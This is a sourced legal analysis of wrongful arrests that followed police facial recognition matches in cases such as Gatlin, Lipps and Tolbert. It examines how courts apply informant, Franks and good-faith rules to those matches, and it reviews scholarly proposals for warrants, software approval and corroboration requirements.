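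Jager later testified that Reno police accepted matches from reputable businesses and that he would not make the same decision now, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In effect, the police gave the software the presumption of reliability that courts give a named citizen. But a casino's reputation is little evidence of how often its software confuses two people. The casino has settled with Killinger, a judge has granted Jager qualified immunity for the arrest, and Killinger is now suing the city. Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, began supporting Killinger in September 2026.

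Maryland police knew even less about their source when they sought warrants for Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county's case.

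Three police departments therefore suspected Williams based on one search by an unidentified person. Their agreement was no stronger evidence than three neighbours repeating the same rumour. The detectives also compared the photographs themselves, and she spent six months in jail. The ACLU represents her, but its account suggests a question any magistrate could have asked: who ran the search?

### Searching with the wrong picture

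In December 2020 two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that Matthew Shute, a transit police detective, used a facial recognition program to compare a frame from a blurred video with more than 250,000 arrest photographs. The man in the frame wore a hood and a surgical mask. The program's manual required high-quality pictures, but the program still returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin.

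On August 9, 2021, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying, "I want to say it's him." When he wavered, a detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified", which gave a judge as little to check as the affidavit in *Aguilar*.

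Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge watched the police video of the lineup and immediately barred the identification from court. Shute testified that he did not consider the process a reliable way to identify a suspect, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. These facts are unusually well supported by the video, the ruling and the detective's testimony. Feldman had hardly any memory of the culprit's face, so his choice added almost no evidence beyond the match.

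Police in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo were looking for a woman who used false identities to withdraw money from banks. West Fargo police ran the photograph on one of her fake identity cards through Clearview AI, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. They shared the result with Fargo police, and a Fargo detective then compared the bank's video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026).

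Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with pictures of the woman inside the banks. He pointed out that a person using a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match to the card would have identified only the person in its photograph. West Fargo's chief disputes part of this. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) reports that he said his department did send surveillance pictures to a state intelligence centre, whose analysis also pointed to Lipps. His department nevertheless decided it did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

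U.S. Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She first appeared in court in North Dakota on October 31, but the detective did not learn until December 5 that she was in custody there, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and the jail released her on Christmas Eve. Ratanpal (2026) of MPR News reports that she spent more than five months in custody. The court dismissed the charges without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring them again.

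In September Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million. She alleges that the woman in the video had a different build, face and tattoos, and that investigators had evidence placing Lipps more than 1,000 miles away. Fargo's temporary rules allow only state or federal bodies to run its face searches, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Those rules might not have protected Lipps if West Fargo's chief is right that the state centre had also named her.

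Wessler told A&E that police would do "all kinds of things" to confirm or refute an anonymous tip, and that they should treat a face match the same way because it is about as reliable. This comparison understates the reliability of a current program working from a clear picture with a strict threshold, but it may overstate the reliability of a search based on a photograph from a fake card.

Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, after a face search correctly identified him in a bank's video. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau had been at the branch that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque. He spent three days in jail. Like the caller in *Florida v. J.L.*, the search led police to a particular man without any reliable information that he had done something illegal, a problem that a magistrate would have missed by asking only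 about the program's error rate.

### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019 for a robbery. According to the ACLU, an officer had confirmed a facial recognition match by eye, and Parks had a verifiable alibi miles away. He spent ten days in jail. The city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

Accounts differ on what police knew. The Washington Post, relying on documents from the lawsuit, says that officers arrested Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another man. Yu and Wessler say that police did not wait for the results. Officers therefore either ignored strong evidence against the match or acted on a visual comparison while a much better test was under way. In either case, asking what had been independently confirmed would have exposed the weakness.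 The Post found no sign that prosecutors ever charged the other man.

Robert Dillon's case is newer, and most of the following comes from his amended complaint of July 2026, whose claims no court has tested. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance video on a computer screen with a phone. The complaint alleges that the sheriff's office in Jacksonville searched for a facial match using those photographs, in which the man's face was shadowed and turned to one side. A sergeant there reported that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon. Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, put the phrase in his warrant application, where a judge could easily have read it as a 93 per cent chance that Dillon was the man in the video.

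The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been too busy that night to follow what the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. That made her a better witness than a passer-by, but it also made Dillon a very unlikely suspect, because he was a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. O'Connell allegedly told the judge that she had picked Dillon, but not that the man was a regular customer or that Dillon lived so far away.

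Dillon says he told O'Connell by phone, seven months before the warrant, that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that O'Connell kept no record of the call and never checked the video for the scar. The culprit had apparently ordered his food online, but police never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records, which might have included his name. A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026).

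### Departments that ignored their own standards

The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that face search results were "strictly investigative leads", and the St. Louis policy said that results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". To learn how often departments follow such rules, The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use face recognition and obtained records about arrests from 40 of them. The records from 17 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate matches. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

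One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Another said that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief. In several cases the only follow-up was an officer's own comparison or a photograph shown to a witness.

The finding counts departments, and a single arrest could be enough for a department to be included, so it does not show that officers failed to corroborate two-thirds of all matches. It also does not show that the people arrested were innocent. The Post appears not to count a witness's choice as independent evidence, although a witness who remembers the culprit can provide some. Departments that keep detailed records and hand them over may differ from those that do not, though the latter seem unlikely to be more careful.

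According to ID Tech, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024. Their department was one of those in the investigation, and its officers had arrested people without independent corroboration in four cases. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended them, saying that officers must be able to "use common sense and available methods", but common sense is a poor safeguard when officers compare two strangers' faces.

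### What the record leaves out

No national body counts face searches, the arrests that follow them or the mistakes. According to the Post, only seven states had laws in January 2025 explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the use of face recognition. A case normally becomes public because a defence lawyer discovers the search and somebody sues or talks to a reporter. Gatlin's public defender learned of the search in his case from a police report, and the video of the lineup surfaced months after his arrest, when an officer mentioned it while testifying.

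Wrongful arrests can take years to become public. Gatlin's became public after nearly three and a half years, and Kimberlee Williams's after almost five. Counts for 2024 and 2025 are therefore likely to grow, and a rising number of known cases does not show that errors are becoming more common.

Wrongful arrests are hard to detect when the person pleads guilty. One of the four people arrested in Florence pleaded guilty to theft. The match may well have been right, but an innocent person facing months in jail before trial also has a reason to accept a deal, and may do so before any lawyer asks how the police found them. The known cases all ended in dropped charges, so they include nobody who was convicted. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug deal, has always maintained that the software matched him wrongly. The ACLU said in its complaint that the program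 had assigned low confidence to the match and that Lynch could not obtain the records he needed to challenge it. His case is not included in the count of 15, and nobody can determine whether it should be without those records.

The list also over-represents mistakes that were easy to prove. Reid, Lipps, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams all lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime. An innocent man who lives two streets from the shop, was at home alone and has no tattoos will find it much harder to clear himself. The Post concluded that basic police work could probably have eliminated most of the suspects it described, but this may be less true of wrongly matched people whose cases never became known.

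Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested are Black, including seven of the eight in the Post's investigation, but there are too few documented cases to establish why. The software's higher false match rates for some groups could account for part of the disparity, but so could the overrepresentation of Black people in galleries of arrest photographs, or differences in whom the police search for and arrest.

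### The case for face searches

Police credit face recognition with solving crimes that had no other leads. The best-known example is the investigation of the January 6, 2021, attack on the U.S. Capitol, which has produced more than 1,200 convictions. That figure does not show how many defendants investigators found through a face search. Federal agents also gathered phone location data and social media posts, so the investigation is better evidence of how a match can help police as a starting point.

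Figures from local police are scarce. Miami's assistant police chief, Armando Aguilar, told the BBC that his officers ran about 450 face recognition searches a year and that these had helped solve several murders, according to Reason's *Miami Police Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition in Arrest of Homeless Man*. The numbers are a few years old, and Aguilar did not say how many searches led nowhere or how many of the murders police would have solved anyway. Still, when police have a clear picture of a murder suspect but no name, a search that takes a few minutes is plainly worth running. Face recognition can also help the defence, as when a Florida lawyer used it to find a witness whose evidence cleared a client accused of vehicular murder.

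No one knows what share of arrests following a match turn out to be wrong, which is the figure that would be useful. A defender could compare the 15 known wrongful arrests with the nearly one million searches that police had run on Clearview alone by the time of the BBC's report, which gives one for every 67,000 searches. That rate is a poor substitute because most searches presumably lead to no arrest, and several of the 15 cases involved other programs.

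Eyewitness identification also has a bad record. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. Without face searches, police would rely more on witnesses in some cases. But face searches compare well only if they replace weak witness identifications, and in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, police used a wrong match to obtain such an identification.

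Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, whose office runs the state's face search system, blames officers. Dillon's first complaint named Gualtieri as a defendant, but the amended one does not. His office told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'", that its training makes this clear, and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely because a search returned his photograph. He is right that independent evidence would have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests. But officers in St. Louis, Jacksonville Beach and Detroit had similar warnings and made the arrests anyway, so a magistrate cannot assume that officers have followed the warnings in a policy.

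## Court rulings on hidden and uncorroborated matches

A magistrate can question a face match only if the officer discloses it. The complaint against Christopher Gatlin used the phrase "has been identified", which gave a judge no reason to ask about software. If the match becomes known only after police have arrested someone or searched a home, a court has to decide whether to exclude the evidence, or whether the person arrested can sue.

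### Proving that an officer misled the judge

The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for misleading affidavits in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Police investigating a rape swore that two people at Jerome Franks's workplace had told them what he usually wore, and that these clothes were like the attacker's. Franks's lawyer offered to show that these officers had never interviewed either person, and that the two had given another officer a somewhat different account. Delaware's courts refused to consider whether the affidavit was true, but the Supreme Court held that a defendant must sometimes be allowed to challenge a sworn statement.

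An Ohio appeals judge, Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, sets out the steps in a case about a hidden face search:

1. The defendant makes a "substantial preliminary showing" that the officer swore to something false, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that probable cause depended on it.
2. The court holds a Franks hearing, where the defendant must prove that the deliberate or reckless falsehood is more likely than not.
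3. The judge strikes out the false statement and rereads the rest. If what remains does not show probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution loses the evidence it produced.

Lower courts have extended the test to omissions. In Ohio, an omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so. Recklessness means having serious doubts about the truth. The reviewing judge then adds the missing facts and asks whether they would have ruled out probable cause.

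Suppose the detective in the invented pharmacy case swore only that face recognition produced a hit on John Doe. To get the judge to sign, he left out that the usual search had returned nobody and that a man in prison had scored higher than Doe. A court would add those facts to the affidavit and decide whether it still showed probable cause. The warrant would probably fail if the match was the only evidence, but it would probably survive if the affidavit also reported Doe's fingerprint on the drug cabinet, even though the detective had deceived the judge.

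*Franks* does not help a defendant who claims only that the software was wrong. The falsehood has to be the officer's, and the Supreme Court expressly excluded lies by an informant from outside the government. The Court added that police cannot shield one officer's lie from challenge by relaying it through a colleague who believes it. By the same reasoning, a police analyst who knowingly overstated a match could make a warrant vulnerable even if the detective believed the analyst.

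The *Franks* test also gives officers a reason not to ask questions. In Robert Williams's case, Detroit's detectives never received the similarity score or the other candidates, so they could not have hidden them from the magistrate. In *Woodruff v. Oliver*, Judge Levy did not fault the officer for omitting Woodruff's pregnancy, which the officer had not known about. Under the rules for informants, an application is weaker if it lacks information about a source, whatever the officer's state of mind, so an officer who asked the analyst nothing would do much worse under *Aguilar* than under *Franks*.

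### When a defective warrant has no consequences

Courts normally exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but *United States v. Leon* (1984) created an exception for officers who reasonably relied on a judge's warrant. The case began when an informant of unproven reliability told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs. Officers watched several homes and then obtained warrants. The lower courts found no probable cause. The Supreme Court let the prosecution use the drugs anyway, reasoning that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct and that the officers had committed none.

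This good-faith exception does not protect an officer who deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, or whose affidavit was so thin that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant. Otherwise, a court can find a search unconstitutional and still admit the evidence. In a North Carolina case summarised by the UNC School of Government, the state's supreme court held a warrantless search unlawful, but the prosecution kept the evidence after a lower court found good faith. Some states, including New Jersey and Pennsylvania, reject the exception under their own constitutions.

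For a face match, whether a court excludes the evidence may depend on what the officer believed about the software. Suppose an officer describes a weak match to a magistrate as an "identification". If the officer had read the warning on the report and knew the description was wrong, the court may exclude the evidence. If the officer sincerely thought that the program identifies people, the court may well admit it, even though the magistrate was just as misinformed.

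Qualified immunity has a similar effect in lawsuits for damages. Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), an officer who obtained a warrant loses this protection if every reasonably competent officer would have known that the affidavit did not show probable cause.

When an officer claims immunity, judges may first decide whether earlier law had clearly established the right at issue, and stop there if it had not. If no earlier court has ruled on face matches, the officer wins, and the next person to sue still has no ruling to cite. Judge Levy's footnote on immunity in *Woodruff* illustrates the problem.

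### How often the search stays hidden

In October 2024 The Washington Post reported on records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years in which officers had used face recognition. According to a passage quoted by the ACLU, arrest reports and interviews showed that the authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" about the searches. This finding does not show how often magistrates were also uninformed. But a defendant who never learns of the search cannot make the preliminary showing that *Franks* requires, so courts are least likely to review the searches that police conceal most effectively.

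Newer reports suggest the practice continued, but they don't give a rate. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction*, published in January 2026, describes police reports that also omit other software, such as programs that sharpen an unreadable number plate. Some of these programs add plausible details that were not in the original image. If an officer writes down the resulting plate number as if a camera had recorded it, the judge has no reason to doubt it.

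Hoodline's *Phoenix Cold-Case 'Breakthrough' Blows Up After Face ID Falls Apart* (2026) reports that a Phoenix court dismissed a murder charge in August 2025 in a decades-old case that had involved face recognition. A judge had found that the detective misled the grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to charge someone. Hoodline is a local news site that writes partly with AI, so its account calls for some caution. The case is still relevant because a grand jury, like a magistrate, hears only the prosecution's side.

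New Jersey's highest court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors must tell defendants about facial recognition searches, as EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports. But defendants receive that information only after the magistrate has signed the warrant.

### *State v. Tolbert*: the affidavit

The fullest judicial treatment of a hidden match came in a case about a killing in Cleveland. On February 14, 2024, city cameras recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit following Blake Story along East 152nd Street, grabbing him and shooting him twice. Story walked away, and paramedics found his body in his bathtub the next day. The gunman returned five to ten minutes after the shooting in different trousers, seemed to look for something on the ground, and then ran towards number 403.

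Detectives kept watching that stretch of road on live cameras. On February 20 they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk come from the area of number 403 and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an office that gathers and shares intelligence for police agencies. The center searched with Clearview AI and named Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole.

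Detective Michael Legg applied for a warrant to search Apartment 1 at number 403 the same day. He described the videos at length but did not mention face recognition. He wrote instead that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification". Police and defence later filled in a good deal that the judge had not seen:

| What Legg told the judge | What he left out |
|---|---|
| The fusion center supplied an identification | A face search returned at least eight photographs, showing several people, and the center called Tolbert a "likely match" |
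| The gunman ran towards number 403 | According to the defence, video showed him entering and leaving number 363 that night, and never 403 |
| The man from the shop used the front entrance of number 403 | That entrance opens directly into Apartment 1 |
| The man was on parole at Apartment 1 | According to the defence, a report from the state's police database did not list that address |

The fusion center's report also carried a disclaimer instructing investigators to treat the results as leads and verify them independently, and prohibiting anyone from using them as evidence in court "or any court filing".

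The judge signed the warrant. Officers searched the apartment the next day, found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and arrested Tolbert. A grand jury indicted him on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

The face search used an image of the man in the shop six days after the killing, never one of the gunman's face. Only the shopper's build, hair, clothes and walk connected him with the gunman. The match may have been quite good evidence of who the shopper was. Detectives had already seen him around number 403 before they had a name, and hardly anyone Clearview might return by mistake would also live there. If Tolbert's parole address was right, and nobody at the center chose him because of it, the shared address is much stronger support than a lineup choice. A candid affidavit might have persuaded the judge that the shopper was Tolbert, but it would also have shown that the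 software had no bearing on whether the shopper was the killer.

### An anonymous informant, and then an appeal

Tolbert's lawyers asked for a Franks hearing in *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected* (2024). At the hearing on January 9, 2025, Legg testified that detectives had compared the shop stills with other pictures of Tolbert to verify the match independently. This check added little, because the detectives already had Tolbert's name and were comparing the same face again.

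Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence in a short ruling from the bench. He said the judge who issued the warrant had in effect received an affidavit based on "an anonymous informant". He added that it would have raised a red flag if the affidavit had disclosed that the source was "admittedly unreliable". He also objected to the mention of parole, which he called "a little poison".

McMonagle chose a sensible comparison but did not apply the rules that come with it. Under *Gates*, an anonymous tip does not invalidate a warrant if the police have confirmed enough of it, so he should have asked what the detectives had confirmed. The parole record may have prejudiced the judge who signed, but it was also the affidavit's most direct link between the suspect and Apartment 1. McMonagle noted that officers sometimes disguise an informant's sex in an affidavit, but this protects a person who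 might suffer for talking, and officers have no comparable reason to hide a computer program.

McMonagle had only excluded evidence, although Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reported that he had dismissed the case. The effect could have been much the same, because prosecutors said they could not convict Tolbert without the evidence, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

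The state appealed. Its lawyers argued that the match was part of a larger investigation and that traditional detective work had reinforced it, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. The ACLU of Ohio, supporting Tolbert, argued that police must tell judges about the technology's sources of error whenever they apply for a warrant. This requirement would go further than *Franks*, under which an omission matters only if it was at least reckless and would have changed the result.

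On September 25, 2025, three appeals judges unanimously reversed the ruling. Calabrese wrote that McMonagle had not made the required findings on whether Legg made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, and whether the rest of the affidavit was enough without it. The court sent the case back for him to make those findings. It did not hold that the affidavit was honest, that it showed probable cause, or that police may keep face searches from a judge.

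It also told him to consider a separate Ohio rule, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015). A suspect had said on a recording that he looked up his victim's address in court records. A detective assumed he had done this online from his computer, and got a warrant for the computer without telling the judge this was an assumption. Ohio's supreme court threw out the evidence. Under the rule, officers may draw reasonable inferences, but they must disclose the facts behind a significant one so that the judge can test it. An inference is more significant the more it bears on probable cause and the more complicated the reasoning behind it.

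*Castagnola* suits face recognition better than *Franks* does. To get from a shop's still image to an "identification," a search produced a list of candidates, an analyst chose one, and a detective trusted that choice. The judge in Cleveland saw none of these steps. *Castagnola* also provides a remedy for negligence, which *Franks* does not. As the ACLU explains in its brief in the case, the court invalidates the warrant if an officer hid an inference intentionally or with conscious indifference. If the officer was merely negligent, the court replaces the inference with the facts behind it and reconsiders probable cause.

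### The second appeal

The trial court excluded the evidence again, and the state appealed again. By April 2026, when the ACLU and its allies filed their brief, the argument had narrowed to what the affidavit showed without the sentence about the fusion center.

The state contended that the sentence did not affect probable cause, because detectives had watched the suspect use a door that led only to Apartment 1. The ACLU replied that Legg had not told the judge where the door led. He had described a three-storey building with several homes in it, and a link to a building does not justify searching one particular apartment. The ACLU has the stronger argument, since courts judge a warrant on what the officer told the magistrate. Legg's omissions hurt the state as well as Tolbert, because telling the judge where the door led might have made the face match unnecessary.

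The ACLU also compared Legg with an officer in *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a federal case from Pennsylvania. A witness had said that a man looked "an awful lot like" the person who threw a punch, but the officer swore that the witness had recognised him. The court found this misleading. Calling a "likely match" an "identification" overstates the evidence in the same way. This comparison does not depend on Clearview's accuracy, so it is more convincing than the brief's broader claim that no face search can reliably identify anyone.

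In its second ruling, the trial court also relied on the disclaimer, holding that a warrant application is a "court filing" in which police could not use the results. This is a weak ground because affidavits routinely contain hearsay that a jury would not be allowed to hear, and a disclaimer on a report cannot decide what counts as probable cause. The disclaimer matters more as evidence of what Legg knew. He acknowledged receiving it, so he could hardly claim to have believed that the search had settled the suspect's identity. Such warnings have not prevented wrongful arrests, but they make recklessness easier to prove afterwards.

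### *Osorio v. Kilmer*: a match and nothing else

In *Tolbert* the police had other evidence and hid the match. Alain Vizcay Osorio, by contrast, alleges that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied solely on face recognition when investigating him for cheque fraud. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He also alleges that Kilmer failed to verify Osorio's identity, although department policy did not allow a match to establish it.

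In early November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

Meredith's rule is close to the one in *Nathanson* and *Aguilar*, that a bare conclusion cannot support a warrant, no matter who reached it. It is stricter than the rule for drug dogs, since under *Florida v. Harris* an alert from a properly tested dog can establish probable cause by itself. His wording fits face recognition only loosely, because a face search concludes only that two pictures look alike, and a person has to infer that someone committed a crime. An officer who could show that a match was unusually reliable might deserve an exception. But according to Osorio's complaint,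 the detective made no such case for his match, and requiring him to check something else first was a small burden.

The judge was ruling on a request to dismiss the suit at the outset, and so had to assume that the allegations were true. Kilmer may yet show that he had other evidence, and he could then raise immunity again. The early timing also helps to explain the difference from *Woodruff*, where the officer had a victim's lineup choice as well as a match, and the judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence.

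### Two cases with other evidence

In a New York burglary case, police used a match much as the warnings recommend. On September 29, 2019, security cameras recorded a man entering a mail room on West 113th Street in Manhattan to steal packages. The police department's face recognition unit returned one possible match, Luis Reyes, and stated that the match was a lead, not probable cause. The detective pulled Reyes's police file, which held photographs of his distinctive forearm tattoos, and rewatched the videos. He then circulated three pictures of the burglar that showed the tattoos, without Reyes's name or mug shot. Officers recognised Reyes from the pictures and arrested him.

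In *People v. Reyes* (2020), reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *OK to Use Evidence Indirectly Obtained Using Facial Recognition Software*, Reyes asked the court to bar any use of the facial recognition search results. Justice Mark Dwyer saw no reason to suppress anything. As far as he knew, no New York criminal court had ever admitted a face match at trial as proof of identity, and experts did not agree that matches were reliable enough. But he reasoned that police may use many techniques to find a suspect that could not be used to convict one. He also refused to order disclosure about the software, calling it "a simple trigger for investigation".

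The first part of this ruling is persuasive because the tattoos, unlike another look at the face, were independent of the match. The detective already had Reyes in mind when he examined them, but anyone could check his comparison against the video. The refusal to order disclosure is harder to extend to other cases. If a detective's only follow-up is to compare the faces again, probable cause still rests almost entirely on the match, and the defence needs to know how reliable the match was.

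A Minnesota judge did examine the software and took a less favourable view of it. In May 2020, somebody took a television from a clinic in Saint Paul during the unrest after the murder of George Floyd. Police circulated screenshots to other agencies and the public. A sheriff's analyst ran one through a program called FaceVACS, reviewed 20 booking photographs and suggested Gerald Archambault as a match. She did not keep the search results.

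After a day-long hearing, Judge Andrew Gordon ruled in September 2024 that neither the program nor the process around it reliably produced accurate results, and he excluded the match. But he refused to dismiss the charge because police had also received a tip naming Archambault, which he held was enough for probable cause.

*State v. Archambault*, which the ACLU attached to its brief in Tolbert's case, therefore gives a human tip the weight that it denies to software. Whether the tip deserved more trust than the match depends on who sent it and why that person was sure. A tipster who knew Archambault well could have deserved more, but someone who had merely seen the screenshot and thought of a man he once met would have had no better basis of knowledge than the program.

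### What the rulings have in common, and whom they bind

These courts were answering different questions:

| Ruling | Evidence besides the match | Ground for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Tolbert*, trial court, January 2025 | Clothes, build, walk and a parole address | The source was like an anonymous informant |
| *Tolbert*, appeals court | The same | The trial judge had made no findings on candour |
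| *Osorio* | None, according to the complaint | An AI conclusion needs corroboration |
| *Reyes* | Tattoos | The match was only a lead |
| *Archambault* | A tip from a person | The software was too unreliable for trial, but the tip was enough |

Only McMonagle expressly compared the software to an informant, and he did so in a spoken remark. Calabrese quoted the Supreme Court's language on the veracity and basis of knowledge of "persons supplying hearsay information", but did not need to decide whether a fusion center or its software counts as such a person. *Osorio* and *Reyes* depend on corroboration, one part of the informant rules. None of the five rulings addresses all three of veracity, basis of knowledge and corroboration.

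The duty of candour cannot replace those rules. If Legg had written that a Clearview search returned Tolbert as a likely match, and attached the disclaimer, he would have hidden nothing important about the search, and that sentence would not have been open to challenge under *Franks*. The judge would still have had to decide how much weight to give a likely match. Candour matters because it gives the magistrate the chance to ask questions, but it provides no standard for judging the answers. Lawsuits such as Robert Dillon's, in which the ACLU alleges that an officer withheld evidence of innocence, also depend on the duty of candour.

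Few of these rulings bind anyone beyond the parties. A trial judge's decision may persuade other judges, but they don't have to follow it, and in the federal courts it does not bind even the same judge in a later case. *Reyes*, *Archambault* and two of the orders in *Tolbert* are all trial-level rulings. The appeals court's decision in *Tolbert* carries more authority, but it mostly specifies which findings trial judges should make.

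*Osorio* is also a trial-level ruling, but an officer who loses a claim of qualified immunity on a point of law can usually appeal before trial. If Kilmer does, the case will go to the Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A published ruling against him would give later plaintiffs in those states the precedent that nobody could cite in *Woodruff*.

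## Proposals for judicial scrutiny

Few court rulings on face matches bind other judges, so legal scholars have proposed other ways to stop a weak match from leading to an arrest. The proposals would require police to get a regulator's approval before they use a program, a warrant before they search, or more evidence before they arrest. Prosecutors might also have to disclose more to the defence afterwards. Robert Williams's arrest is a useful test of these proposals because its causes are well documented. The police had a poor picture, an examiner chose him from 243 candidates, and the lineup witness had seen only the video.

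### Approving the software first

Fraerman (2024), in *Relying on Unreliable Tech*, doubts that courts can keep unreliable tools out of police work. Using gunshot sensors, face recognition and rapid DNA machines as examples, Fraerman argues that police fail to screen such tools before using them and that the Fourth Amendment gives defendants no real way to challenge their reliability. Fraerman wants regulation from outside the courts and, if police keep using unreliable tools, suppression of the resulting evidence by courts.

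The gunshot cases support the complaint about courts, since most of those judges never had to decide how reliable ShotSpotter was. A regulator could also test a program once on behalf of all the departments that use it, while a judge rules on one defendant's case at a time.

The law professor Andrew Ferguson included similar safeguards in a framework for legislation in 2021. He would require independent testing, certification and regular audits, with separate results for different groups of people, and would forbid police to use programs that fail. He also suspects that courts could be stricter about a program's errors than about an officer's. The Supreme Court forgives reasonable mistakes by officers who have to decide quickly, but in *Herring v. United States* (2009) it suggested that police might be reckless to rely on a warrant database with systemic errors. Ferguson thinks a face recognition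 system's recurring errors deserve the same suspicion because people design the system in advance, though he concedes that courts would have to accept this argument.

In Williams's case, screening might have removed the NEC program, which dated from about 2011, but that program never returned his photo. The Rank One program that returned it was newer and might have passed. Approval would have protected him only if it had required a minimum image quality and the state police had followed that requirement. Suppression would not have helped him, because prosecutors dropped the charge before trial.

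### A warrant before the search

*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes requiring police to get a warrant before running a face search. They could search only when investigating serious or violent crimes, with exceptions such as identifying the dead, and only with a system that met minimum accuracy standards across races. Two trained officers would have to reach the same conclusion before anyone treated the result as a probable match. Police would have to tell people immediately if a face search had contributed to their arrest, and could not use evidence obtained by breaking these rules.

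Police run the search because they have no suspect, so it is not obvious what they would need probable cause to believe. Ferguson, who also favours a warrant, would have police show that a serious felony had occurred and that they had reason to expect the gallery to include the person they are trying to identify. He would ban using the technology to monitor the public generally, and would prefer to ban using it to track a particular person through camera footage. If a legislature did allow tracking, he would require police to meet the standard for a wiretap, which includes showing that other methods would not work.

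Ferguson's condition about the gallery is a good one, because the reliability of a match depends heavily on whether the culprit is in it. It probably would not have saved Williams, though. The video plainly showed a theft, and a judge could reasonably have assumed that a thief in Detroit had a Michigan licence or identity card. Restricting searches to violent crimes would have saved him, since the thief took the watches without violence. But that restriction would also end face searches for all shoplifting, including cases with excellent pictures.

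A search warrant of this kind protects privacy better than it protects against mistakes, because the judge signs it before there is a match to examine. Under the rules for informants, by contrast, police need no permission to ask a question, and the magistrate judges only the answer. If police had to name the picture and the gallery in the warrant, that record would still make it harder for them to hide a failed search or an edited image later.

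Jones lists Washington, Colorado, Montana and Utah as states that already require warrants, but the exceptions are wide. Colorado police can search without one when they need to develop leads, which is the usual reason for a face search. Utah requires a warrant for biometric surveillance, but to compare one picture with a database, police need only describe the crime and give facts that connect the person with it. Congress has passed no equivalent. A bill that would halt federal use of the technology and withhold grants from states without similar limits has stalled repeatedly since 2020.

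### Other evidence before the arrest

Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, focuses on the step from match to arrest. She proposes requiring corroboration before a face match can establish probable cause, and would apply the same rule to searches of phone location data and internet search terms. Under her proposal, evidence does not count as corroboration if the match tainted or largely produced it.

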